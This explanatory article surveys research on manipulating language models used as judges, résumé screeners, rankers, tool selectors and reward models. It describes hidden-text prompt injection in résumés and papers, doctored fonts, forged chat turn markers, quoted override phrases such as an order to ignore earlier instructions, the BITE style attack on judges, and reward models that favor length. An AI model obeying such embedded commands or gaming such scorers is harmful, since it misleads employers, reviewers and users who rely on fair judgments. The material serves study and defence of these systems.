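# Text optimized to win the judgment of language models

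## How language models score, rank and choose text written by others

A large language model is a program that learns, from very large amounts of text, to continue or answer whatever it is given. Such models became famous for writing text, but organizations now also use them to grade answers, sort job applications, order products for a shopper, pick software tools for an automated assistant and supply the reward in the training of other models. A model used in any of these ways is a *selector*, because its output determines which texts do well. Whoever writes the texts then has a reason to write for the selector, which can improve a text or only raise its score.

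### Five roles

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades an answer or compares two. For example, a company can test whether its new customer-service chatbot beats the old one by having a third model read both chatbots' replies to each question and pick the better one. The team behind the winning chatbot gains a release, a sale or a place on a leaderboard.

A *screener* admits or rejects candidates. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes a model that compares a résumé with a job description and returns a score, a ranking or a verdict. The applicant writes the résumé and stands to gain an interview. The Irish Times reported in *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) that AI filtering rejects the vast majority of applications, so many of them may never reach a human reader.

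Sellers and publishers write for a *ranker*, which puts products, pages or passages in order for a query. For example, when a shopper asks for a camera, the model reads ten descriptions, each from the company selling that camera. In AI search, the model instead writes an answer from several web pages, and a publisher gains when the answer cites its page early and at length.

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task by calling other software. When it chooses which software to call, it acts as a *tool selector*. Suppose a traveler asks for a flight and three booking tools are available. The agent reads the name and description that each tool's developer wrote and uses them to choose a tool, and the developer of that tool gets the booking.

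In the last role, the text being scored has no human writer. During reinforcement learning, a *reward model* scores the outputs of another model, the *policy*, and training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. For example, the policy writes a reply to a request for a recipe, and the reward model gives the reply a number. If an empty habit of phrasing scores well, the policy learns to use it more often, even if nobody intends any deception.

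### From a text to a decision

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function of the texts under review and a context, meaning the instructions, criteria and examples in the prompt. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between pointwise judging, where the model scores one text alone (such as giving a summary four out of five), pairwise judging, where it picks the better of two, and listwise judging, where it orders a whole list.

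A language model's judgment of a text depends on the format and the prompt. Results therefore don't convert reliably between these formats, even though scores imply an order and enough comparisons make a list. Li and colleagues note that a model can give answer A a 5 and answer B only a 4, yet pick B when it compares them side by side. Its choices can also be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The order of presentation also affects the result, so Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, a benchmark of ranking manipulation, shuffle every product list ten times and take the median rank.

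A language model's yes/no verdict is often based on a numerical score. To detect manipulated product descriptions, Nimase and colleagues ask Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether a description contains material meant to influence a ranking system. They flag the description if the probability the model assigns to "Yes" is above a chosen threshold, so a writer only has to keep that probability from exceeding the threshold to pass.

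Reward models usually output a single number instead of text. Developers build one by replacing a language model's final layer, which normally gives a probability for each possible next piece of text, with a layer that gives one score. They then train the model on pairs of answers so that the answer people preferred gets the higher score. The score has no natural unit, and only differences between answers to the same request mean much. But a small edit that would leave a grade on a five-point scale unchanged still changes the score slightly, and an optimizer can use these small changes to find edits that raise it.

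### Score and quality

Write J(x) for the score that a selector gives text x, and Q(x) for the quality that matters: how correct an answer is, how well an applicant would do the job, how well a camera suits the shopper. The judging error is e(x) = J(x) − Q(x). An edit that turns x into x′ then changes the score by

J(x′) − J(x) = [Q(x′) − Q(x)] + [e(x′) − e(x)].

An optimizer who cares only about winning will raise the judge's score J in whichever way is easier, by improving the text's quality Q or by shifting the judge's error in the text's favor. Honest improvement raises J by raising Q, while manipulation raises J more than Q and, in the clear cases, does not raise Q at all. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) construct such a case by adding a sentence with no new qualification to a résumé, so any change in rank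 it causes has to come from the error.

The formula fits a judge of answers better than it fits the other roles. Editing an answer can improve it, and the answer is what the model is judging. A résumé or product description only describes the thing being judged, so rewording a résumé doesn't make the applicant more skilled. Honest editing of such a text means correcting an error that hurt the writer's case, for instance by adding a relevant certificate that the first draft left out. Editing becomes manipulation when it raises the score above what the applicant or product deserves.

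*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) draws a similar distinction for people who face any automated decision. It calls a response to a decision rule improvement if it changes the true outcome, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. For example, a software company might count applicants' contributions to open-source projects. The rule encourages skill if contributing makes people better engineers, but if skilled engineers merely happen to contribute more, applicants who pile up contributions are gaming it. Telling the two apart requires knowing what causes what, which the applicant's change alone doesn't show. The paper also shows that a rule based on a symptom of skill can still produce real improvement, provided that raising the skill and the symptom together is easier than raising the symptom alone. Text usually fails that condition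 because an applicant can claim a skill in one line without spending months acquiring it.

The line between gaming and improvement is disputed, partly because someone has to choose Q. Miller and colleagues concede that "gaming" often carries a moral judgment, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system. They cite work by Burrell and colleagues arguing that people can have a legitimate claim to some control over decisions about them, whether or not they are gaming the system. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) give the two sides different goals. The web publisher tries to maximize its own visibility, while the search engine tries to make the most relevant sources visible. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops the usual assumption that features divide in advance into real and cosmetic ones. In its model, manipulation and improvement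 coexist, and the classifier in use determines which changes count as manipulation.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, proposes four tests for web content. Its facts and qualifications must stay true, and readers must be able to verify its evidence. It must inform the user without giving the model hidden commands, and it must disclose its commercial intent without inventing faults in competitors. These tests work well for extreme cases but are harder to apply to an accurate summary that a seller places at the top of a page solely for machine readers, or to an instruction that a rewriting program add statistics wherever possible. The model selecting the text may reward an invented statistic, which harms the reader, as much as a true one, which helps.

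### Why selection alone favors mistakes

The error can grow even without manipulation. Suppose a seller has ten equally good descriptions of the same camera and submits the one the judge scores highest. The judge is unbiased, and its error on each description is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since the descriptions differ only in the judge's error, the winner is the one with the highest error, which is about 1.5 on average.

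Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. Even unbiased estimates disappoint on average once someone selects the highest. Their own illustration, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options of equal value and an expected disappointment of 0.85. For n variants the expected error of the winner is

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) the probability of a draw below x. Any of the n variants can win (the factor n), and it wins with error x if the other n − 1 all fall below x. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, tabulates the expected gap between the highest and lowest draw, and by symmetry the expected maximum is half of it.

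| Variants of equal quality | Expected error of the best-scoring one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The growth is slow. Going from 10 variants to 100 adds about one standard deviation, and Cook's approximation for large samples gives only about 3.2 standard deviations for 1,000 variants. Equal quality is the worst case. If quality also varies among the ten variants, with a standard deviation of 1 and independently of the errors, the winner's expected score is about 2.2 above average, and half of that lead reflects better quality. Choosing by score then still picks better text on average than choosing at random, but the score overstates the improvement.

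Whether harder selection stays harmless depends on how the errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also set a measure equal to a goal (here, quality) plus an independent error, and ask how well the two correlate among the top scorers. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation fades extremely slowly as selection gets harder. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, the correlation can turn negative, which means that a higher score among the top scorers points to lower quality.

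If a judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.99, selection is safe down to about the top one in 50 billion on their rough criterion for normal errors. Heavy-tailed errors include rare, enormous ones, such as full marks for a meaningless string. With these errors, keeping less than the top 14% can already backfire, and safely keeping the top 1%, as in picking the best of 100, requires a correlation of 0.99995.

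The worked example also treats the judge's error as random, which would make it easy to reduce by scoring each text several times and averaging. Much of a real selector's error depends on features of the text, so it remains after averaging. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how answer length could be such a feature. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to treat length as quality, and selecting by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. A writer who knows this can write a longer answer instead of producing a hundred variants.

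*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant, that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. All four apply to text. The *regressional* case occurs when chance decides which of several equally good variants wins. Length is a *causal* case, because it correlates with quality without producing it. In the *extremal* case, optimization makes text so unusual that the old correlation no longer holds. In the *adversarial* case, someone actively manipulates the measure.

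### What the optimizer knows

Security researchers classify attackers by their access to the selector. A *white-box* attacker has the selector's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and can compute which small changes to a text would raise its score. A *black-box* attacker can only submit texts and see the output. A *no-access* attacker can do neither and relies on general knowledge of what kinds of text such models tend to select.

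Most job applicants get one attempt and no feedback. Web publishers can query a public search engine as often as they like, but Martinez points out that they generally see neither the full set of pages the engine retrieved nor the scores it gave them. A policy in training receives a score for each output it submits, which makes it a black-box optimizer that can make more queries than any applicant could.

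An attacker can have a ranker's weights without knowing its prompt. In the main comparison by Nimase and colleagues, the white-box attackers optimize against the ranker's weights but under a different prompt from the one in use, while a black-box search called TAP gets its feedback from the deployed system, which runs the actual prompt. Labels also vary between papers. Their benchmark uses "black-box" for a method that asks a model once for a persuasive addition and never queries the ranker, which counts as no access under the definitions above.

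### Measuring success

The simplest measure for rankings is rank gain, the number of places a text climbs. Baxi and colleagues, who have a model order ten résumés for an IT support job, report the average gain over repeated rounds alongside a success rate, the share of rounds in which the résumé climbs at all. A higher success rate doesn't always mean a larger average gain. When DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked a mixed pool in which one applicant had added a sentence of self-praise, applicants with ten years' experience who did this climbed in 59% of rounds and those with five years in 41%. But the average gain was 1.5 places for the stronger candidates and 3.0 for the weaker ones, because a résumé already near the top has little room to rise.

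*Normalized rank gain* is the number of places a text rises divided by the largest rise possible in a list of that length, so a move from eighth to second of ten counts as 6/9, or 0.67. This makes lists of different lengths comparable. Nimase and colleagues also report the share of texts that finish first and, separately, the share that an edit moves into first place. They need both because 9% of their texts ranked first without any edit.

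The main measure for yes/no decisions is the *false-positive rate*, which is the share of bad answers that a judge accepts or the share of clean texts that a manipulation detector flags. Knowing that a detector catches most attacks is of little use without this rate.

AI search needs its own measures because its output is prose. Aggarwal and colleagues measure the share of an answer's words that appear in sentences citing a source. Their second measure does the same but gives less weight to later sentences. For the third, "subjective impression", a language model rates qualities such as relevance and the likelihood of a click. Martinez objects that this judge comes from the same model family as the system being tested.

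Rank gain and visibility both measure J. To show that J rose more than Q, an experiment has to establish Q independently, using identical résumés, answers already known to be wrong, or a separate "gold" score that the optimizer never sees. Results also depend heavily on small choices in the set-up. Nimase and colleagues found that, within a single role, the evaluation script alone could change a method's measured gain five-fold.

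### How separate literatures arose

Keyword stuffing is older than language models. Search engines matched the words of a query against the words on a page, so publishers repeated likely queries on their pages, sometimes in text hidden from readers. The trick is still used in hiring. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), a study of attacks on résumé screeners, lists concealed repetition of job-related keywords alongside hidden instructions to the model.

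The theory of strategic classification developed separately. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) traces it to Hardt and colleagues, who in 2016 modeled people spending resources to change their features and get a favorable decision, without changing the underlying quality being judged. Kleinberg and Raghavan later included people who actually improve. Work on reward models came from AI training. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how optimizing against an imperfect reward model affects a gold score. Its experiments did not cover deliberate manipulation because the models involved were judged not yet capable of it.

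Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term *generative engine optimization* (GEO) in November 2023 for editing web content to make it more visible in AI-written answers. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results for each query, had another model rewrite one of the five in one of nine styles, and compared how much of the answer drew on that page with and without the rewrite. Adding quotations raised the page's position-weighted share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%. This increase is the source of the often-repeated claim that GEO lifts visibility by "up to 40%". Keyword stuffing lowered the share to 17.7%. Martinez cautions that the model was given the page in every trial, so the figure doesn't measure whether an engine would have found the page or whether more people would have clicked on it. The test collection from this work, GEO-bench, is unrelated to the later GEO-BENCH by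 Nimase and colleagues.

Attacks on judges became a topic of their own in 2024. The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues includes two papers from that year. Raina and colleagues studied how robust models are as assessors, and Shi and colleagues made a judge select a response of the attacker's choosing. Shi's attack used *prompt injection*, in which a model treats text it is reading as an instruction. Tool selection has drawn less attention. Martinez's survey reports it as one result in a study of search engines, where Nestaas and colleagues made models choose some plugins up to 7.2 times as often. The products they tested have since changed.

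## Commands and credentials hidden in the text under review

A PDF file specifies which characters to draw and their position, size and color. A person who opens the file sees the page drawn this way, but software that prepares the file for a language model often copies only the characters, without their color or size. A white sentence on a white background is therefore invisible to the person but looks like any other sentence in the copied text.

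The copied text then joins the instructions. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, write the model's input as

X = s ‖ q ‖ T,

where s is the operator's standing instructions, q the user's request (such as "review this paper"), T the text extracted from the document, and ‖ means that one piece follows directly on another. The model processes X as one sequence. Its training has taught it to follow instructions, and nothing in the sequence reliably marks a sentence in T as material to judge instead of an order to carry out. If T contains a request for a high score, the model may grant it. Security researchers call this *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker plants the command in a document and never talks to the model. According to Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, the technique became widely known in March 2023, when the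 researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot produce false information.

Hidden text can affect a model's judgment only if the tool that extracts the document's text passes it on. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, put white text and tiny text above the title of a paper and checked which tools passed it on. ChatGPT's web service, the software library PyMuPDF, and Mistral's document reader working from the PDF all did. Google's Gemini web service and Mistral's reader working from an image of the page did not.

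White text is the simplest way to hide a command. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) altered a font so that the code for one character displays as another. The reader sees ordinary black words of normal size, but the extracted text contains a command.

Hiding the text only keeps it from human readers. In Keuper's test, all of these tools passed the sentence on when it was printed in black.

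### What applicants hide

Hidden text can also be plain data, such as a list of skills. A command works only if the model follows it, which is why *ResumeShield* defines the weakness as applicants' text reaching the channel meant for instructions. A hidden skill only has to be counted as part of the résumé, so it also works on older software that searches for keywords.

Applicants who hide text in their résumés mostly hide data rather than commands. For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (USENIX Security Symposium, August 2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment-software company hireEZ. One pool held 83,277 résumés from July 2024 to November 2025. The other held 113,405 from July 2019 to December 2025, drawn from employers' applicant-tracking systems.

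The researchers built two detectors. The Hybrid Cascade Detector first measures every piece of text in the file. It flags type smaller than 4 points, text almost the same color as its background, regions where the pixels hardly vary, and regions with almost no ink. These rules flag about 2% of résumés. GPT-5 then reads only the flagged excerpts and decides whether each is an attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as a watermark fragment that a file converter left behind.

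The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer instead gives GPT-5 pictures of the pages along with the extracted text, and asks what in the text a person could not see. It should catch a doctored font, which would pass all four of the other detector's rules. But it costs 134 times as much per résumé and sometimes reports visible text as hidden, so the researchers used the cheaper detector for the full count.

They ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand for deliberately hidden text. They found it in all 100 of the checked résumés that both detectors had flagged, 60 of 100 that only the cheaper detector had flagged, 41 of 85 that only the other had flagged, and none of 100 that neither had flagged.

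The cheaper detector flagged 2,030 résumés in the full collection, 1.19% of the recent pool and 0.91% of the longer-running one. Zhang and colleagues call this a lower bound, which is a little too confident. Their own check implies about 110 false alarms among the 793 résumés this detector flagged in the test, more than the 41 confirmed cases that it missed and the other detector caught. But finding no hidden text in a sample of 100 unflagged résumés is statistically compatible with hidden text in up to about 3% of all unflagged résumés, which would put the true rate near 4%. "About 1%" is a fair summary of the count, though the true rate could be further above that figure than below it.

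The hidden text contained only data in 90.5% of the flagged résumés from the recent pool and 95.7% of those from the other. Most often it was a list of skills. Other applicants hid work experience, certificates or requirements copied word for word from the job posting. The hand check covered whether text was hidden and meant to influence a screener, not whether it was false, so some applicants may have hidden skills they really have.

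Judging by the percentages, only about 140 résumés in the whole collection, or one in 1,400, contained a command. Around 60% of those combined several techniques, typically an order to ignore earlier instructions followed by a recommendation to hire. About 28% simply made a request such as "Hire Me". None contained the machine-optimized strings studied in much of the academic work on prompt injection.

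This mix defeats detectors that look for commands. In a test set with 100 manipulated résumés among 10,000, PromptGuard found 5 and PromptArmor 7. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged nearly every résumé.

Accounts of the trend disagree, partly because the paper's abstract reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, while the figures in the body show a rise and then a fall. *ResumeShield* repeats that prevalence rose. Nordqvist (2026), in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*, describes a rapidly spreading trend and calls all the hidden text "instructions". In the longer-running pool, the flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 through 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024 and was back at 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the recent pool, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The estimated number of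 flagged résumés in that pool still grew, because the total volume of résumés grew faster than the share fell.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the decline, but their only evidence is the timing. Hidden skills already appear in the résumés from 2019, before screening with language models was common, and those applicants were presumably trying to match keyword searches.

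The researchers do not know whether any of this helped the applicants, because the records contained no hiring decisions and they chose not to test the hidden text on live screening systems.

### Controlled tests on résumé screeners

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* measured how hidden text changes a model's verdict on job candidates. The researchers took 150 pairs of job postings and candidate profiles from LinkedIn data and had each model label the candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then inserted one of four kinds of hidden text in one of four places and counted how often the label rose. The four kinds were a command to treat the candidate as a strong match, keywords from the job posting, an invented past job that fitted the posting, and a false notice that the employer had relaxed its requirements. The table gives the share of candidates whose label rose,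 averaged over the four places, for some of the models.

| Model | Command | Keywords | Invented job | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 17.9% | 9.2% | 26.8% | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
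| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |

The false notice usually did best and the keywords worst, but the hidden texts differed in more than type. The paper's example of a command is a single sentence. Its false notice makes the same point about ten times, and several of those lines tell the model to treat every applicant as a strong match, so the notice was partly a command too, and a much longer one. The models could also read the web-page code that made the text invisible, which was a sign that it had been hidden. Text extracted from a PDF would not include that sign.

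How much the model reasoned before answering could matter more than what the hidden text contained. GPT-5 mini raised nearly every candidate under all four attacks when it used minimal reasoning, but about one in five when it used high reasoning.

The most vulnerable position in the résumé varied by model. Text at the end raised GPT-4o mini's labels in 50.5% of cases, more than text in any other position. It raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's labels in only 22.4% of cases, compared with 40.7% for text in fields such as the candidate's name or location. The paper describes these fields as the weak spot in one passage and the end of the résumé as the weak spot in another.

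A rising label doesn't prove that an unsuitable person got through, since the first label may have been too low. The researchers therefore asked three people with hiring experience to label 61 of the pairs. They often disagreed, but all three judged 19 candidates unsuitable. The models rated 5.3% of these candidates as at least a potential match without hidden text, and 42.2% with it when averaged over models, attacks and positions. The sample is small, but people judged these candidates' quality independently of the models.

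The hidden skill list, which applicants used most, was thus the weakest attack on most of these models. It may still help applicants in practice. The experiment gave each model the candidate's profile as running text, but Zhang and colleagues point out that commercial systems typically sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education first, and often filter on keywords. A planted skill can get a résumé past that filter, while a planted command may be lost during the sorting. Neither study tested a commercial system from start to finish.

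### Hidden prompts in scientific papers

Scientific papers are a simpler test of commands, because a reviewer who gives a PDF to a chatbot doesn't run a keyword filter first. Many reviewers seem to use chatbots. Lin cites an estimate that language models substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the sentences in reviews for AI conferences after ChatGPT's release.

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions in papers on the preprint server arXiv. Lin searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three outlined which strengths the model should praise and which trivial weaknesses it should mention. The same wording recurs across papers, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. The search could find only papers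 with the text in a public version, so it gives little indication of how common the practice is.

Some defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who use AI despite a ban. Lin replied that a trap doesn't need to include a request for praise, and could just as well instruct the model to review a completely different paper. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, classed hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct for its 2026 meeting.

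Three studies from 2025 appear to disagree about whether such commands work. Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. Adding two sentences of praise and instruction brought the share of accepting scores to 100% for several models. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another AI conference, and a hidden command raised the average rating only from 6.86 to 7.21 out of ten. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues took five prompts that authors had hidden in arXiv papers, inserted them in two papers that ICLR had rejected, and found no measurable effect on GPT-4o's ratings.

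The results disagree partly because the models were already generous without hidden text. Keuper counts any score from "borderline accept" upward as acceptance. Human reviewers gave such scores 43% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 94% of the time with no hidden text, so the command could add only six percentage points. Hidden text had a clearer effect in the reverse test, where it called the paper bad and asked for low scores. Acceptance then fell to 0% for five of the ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Collu and colleagues also had little room to find a rise, since in their first trial GPT-4o gave the two rejected papers average ratings of 8.3 and 8 before any tampering. Keuper concludes that authors don't need to cheat, because the models will mostly praise their papers anyway.

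Two of the studies tested GPT-5-mini, and the effect was far larger in Keuper's. The model's acceptance rate there rose from 54% to 100%, compared with a change of 0.35 points on a ten-point scale in the study by Zhu and colleagues. But Keuper used a command to give high scores, while Zhu and colleagues used one to write a positive review without negatives and didn't mention the score. When Zhu and colleagues switched to a command to give ten out of ten, GPT-5-mini did so for 30% of the papers, although it had never given a ten before. The older GPT-4o-mini did so for 57%. A command to list only one weakness worked in 30% of reviews by GPT-5-mini and up to 81% of those by GPT-4o-mini.

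Keuper put the command directly before the paper's extracted text, while Zhu and colleagues put theirs inside the PDF. The command's position in the document made little difference. 62.7% of papers got an 8 when the command was on the first page, compared with 59.2% when it was in the middle. Repeating the command nine times worked no better than repeating it three times.

The wording of the reviewer's own prompt also affects scores. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to be critical and gave it a reference paper for each possible score, one that all its human reviewers had given that score. The model still gave half of the ICLR papers an 8. When the researchers instead told it to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee, it gave an 8 to only 7%. Based on the published distributions, this lowered the average by about one point, nearly three times as much as the general hidden command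 had raised it. Lin likewise found that hidden prompts made no difference when the model was asked for critical comments.

The study of real prompts from arXiv conflicts less with the others than it seems. Most of those prompts closely resemble the general command that Zhu and colleagues used, and an effect of a third of a point is easy to miss with only two papers. In the first trial by Collu and colleagues, the average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other.

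Collu and colleagues suggest that the real prompts failed because they contradicted the reviewer's explicit request and lacked the markers that chat systems use to separate speakers' turns. Their own prompts imitated these markers and generally succeeded in tests on 26 rejected papers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, success depended heavily on using the right markers, so it helps an attacker to know which model the reviewer uses. Inserting several prompts at once partly made up for not knowing. Markers can't be the whole explanation, because a 155-word prompt by Ye and colleagues raised GPT-4o's ratings without any.

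In Keuper's test, hidden text praising the paper moved the acceptance rates of DeepSeek-R1 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B by three percentage points or less. But in 56% to 70% of cases, these models gave scores that don't exist on the review form. They are poor reviewers rather than secure ones, because they ignored the reviewer's instructions much as they ignored the hidden command. Keuper speculates that following instructions precisely makes a model easier to manipulate. That doesn't seem inevitable, given that GPT-5-mini was more resistant than GPT-4o-mini and given the effect of more reasoning in the résumé tests.

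Newer models have since replaced the ones in these three studies. The more recent *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested explicit manipulation on several purpose-built reviewing systems, using 50 rejected papers. Two of the systems changed their scores only mildly on one of the two measures. The paper's own system had the smallest average change, but the standard deviation of its score changes was 2.46 points on one measure and 1.85 on the other, so individual papers' scores can shift a lot even when the average change is small.

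## Praise, style and unsupported claims that win without commands

A writer can also raise a text's score without giving the model commands. If someone asks how long to boil an egg, "Ten minutes for a hard yolk" is a complete answer. A language model may still give a higher grade to a longer reply with a heading, an italicized key phrase and a cheerful closing line, though the person needs none of these. Careful answers tend to be longer, tidier and more confident than careless ones and to cite more sources, so a model can mistake these features for quality. A writer can add any of them only for effect, which raises the judging error e(x) and leaves the quality Q(x) unchanged.

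### Style edits that raise a judge's score

*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called BITE, which uses only a judge's scores to learn which edits that judge rewards. It chooses among eight edits drawn from earlier research on judges' biases: a cheerful tone, an appeal to authority, padding, a claim that other people approve, an irrelevant aside, formatting such as bold and italics, a rewrite as structured data, and an emoji. A small model, Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B, makes the chosen edit.

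The choice is a *contextual bandit* problem, named after slot machines. A gambler who doesn't know which machine pays best has to split a limited number of coins between trying machines out and playing the best one so far. Here the machines are the edits and each coin is one query to the judge. In every round, BITE takes one of the three best answers found so far, turns the question and answer into a list of numbers x, and picks the edit b with the largest value of

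x·θ_b + α√(xᵀA_b⁻¹x).

The first term is the predicted gain in score from edit b, based on what b added to similar answers. The second term is large when the program has rarely tried b on such answers, and α sets how strongly the program favors experimenting. The program then uses the judge's score for the new answer to update θ_b and A_b. The attack ends after 25 rounds.

The starting answers came from GPT-4.1-mini, and the questions came from two chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto. On a nine-point scale, BITE raised scores by an average of 1.35 points with Llama-3.3-70B as judge, 1.36 with o3-mini, 1.73 with Gemini-2.5-Flash, 1.91 with DeepSeek-R1 and 2.01 with Qwen3-235B. A prompt-injection detector from OpenAI flagged all the ordinary injections that Yang and colleagues used for comparison, but none of BITE's answers, which contain no commands.

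Most of the gain didn't depend on the learning. The table shows the average rise on AlpacaEval when the judge graded one answer at a time.

| Method | Questions with a factual answer | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite for fluency and clarity | 1.38 | 0.90 |
| The same kind of rewrite repeated, best version kept | 1.86 | 1.09 |
| Edits picked at random from the eight | 2.73 | 1.81 |
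| Edits picked by BITE | 2.85 | 1.85 |

Picking edits at random did nearly as well as BITE, probably because 25 queries allow only about three tries per edit. All the repeated methods keep the highest of many scores, so some of their gain is luck. But luck doesn't explain why the eight edits beat repeated rewriting, which had just as many tries.

To find out what raised each judge's scores, Yang and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts the change in score from changes in 18 measurable features of the text. All five judges gave higher scores to answers with more words and more italics. Other features had opposite effects on different judges. Special characters raised scores from Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3 but lowered scores from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

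But the shared preference for length seems to explain little of the gain. When the researchers estimated how much simple features such as length and headings contributed to each score and subtracted it, the average for BITE's AlpacaEval answers went from 8.55 to 8.57. A more flexible model using all 18 features gave 8.48. Either the judges respond to something these counts don't capture, or a feature's effect varies too much from answer to answer for such a correction to work.

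Answers optimized for one judge mostly failed to raise the score from another. Those optimized against Qwen3 transferred relatively well to other judges, but answers optimized against other judges transferred poorly to Qwen3, even though BITE's direct attacks raised scores more on Qwen3 than on any other judge. Answers optimized for other judges transferred best to DeepSeek-R1. Yang and colleagues suspect that other models learned from Qwen3's output and inherited its preferences, but they didn't test this. The luck mentioned above may also explain part of the failure to transfer, since a lucky score from one judge is no reason to expect a high score from another.

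### Praise in tool descriptions

Praise doesn't make a tool better, so it shouldn't affect which tool an agent chooses unless it tells the agent something useful. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested this with pairs of listings for tools that did the same job, such as fetching a weather forecast. Both descriptions contained the same functional text, but one also contained praise, and neutral filler evened out the length. A script confirmed that the praise included no numbers, units or words about what the tool could do. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini each had to call exactly one of the two tools, and Wang ran every pair in both orders. Wang fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

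The table shows how many percentage points each addition added to the share of trials in which the model chose the edited tool.

| Added to one listing | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A superlative ("A world-class weather forecast tool") | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity with developers | +18 | +16 |
| Endorsement by unnamed experts | +7 | +24 |
| A promised good outcome | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
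| A checkable specification, such as a 9 km forecast grid | +28 | +40 |

With all four kinds of praise, nano chose the tool 96% of the time, up from 53%. A specification worked about as well as a superlative. Treating them alike is somewhat reasonable, because the agent can't check either claim when it chooses, and a provider can invent a grid size as easily as an adjective. But a user can later discover that a stated grid size is false, which isn't possible with a claim as vague as "world-class".

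Wang held out three types of task until the analysis was final. On those tasks, all four kinds together still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests, but these tests were unlikely to detect effects smaller than about 16 to 26 points.

A listing's position mattered even more than the praise. When the two listings were identical, both models picked the one shown first in about 86% of trials. In an earlier exploratory experiment with two neutral listings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead picked the second in 79% of trials. If an experiment doesn't vary the order, an effect of position can therefore look like an effect of wording.

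Praise hurts the user when it leads an agent to pick a tool that can't do the job, but if two tools are equally good, only the provider that loses the customer is worse off. Nano and mini never picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise. But when a tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, praise raised the rate at which nano picked it from 16% to 51%, and the rate for mini from 0% to 21%.

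The errors clustered in tasks that needed a conversion or a close comparison. For a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool limited to 5 MB over one that allowed 2 GB in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. For an email to 120 recipients, nano never chose a tool limited to three recipients without praise, but did so in 20% of trials with it. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because Wang separated numerical limits from the others only after seeing the results, and because the praise also made the listing longer in these trials.

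Nano could mostly read numerical limits written in sentences, as long as there was no praise beside them. It chose the capable tool in 84% of trials when the listings were in prose without praise, but in only 49% when the prose praised the weaker tool. Stating the limits in separate fields, also without praise, raised the rate from 84% to 88%.

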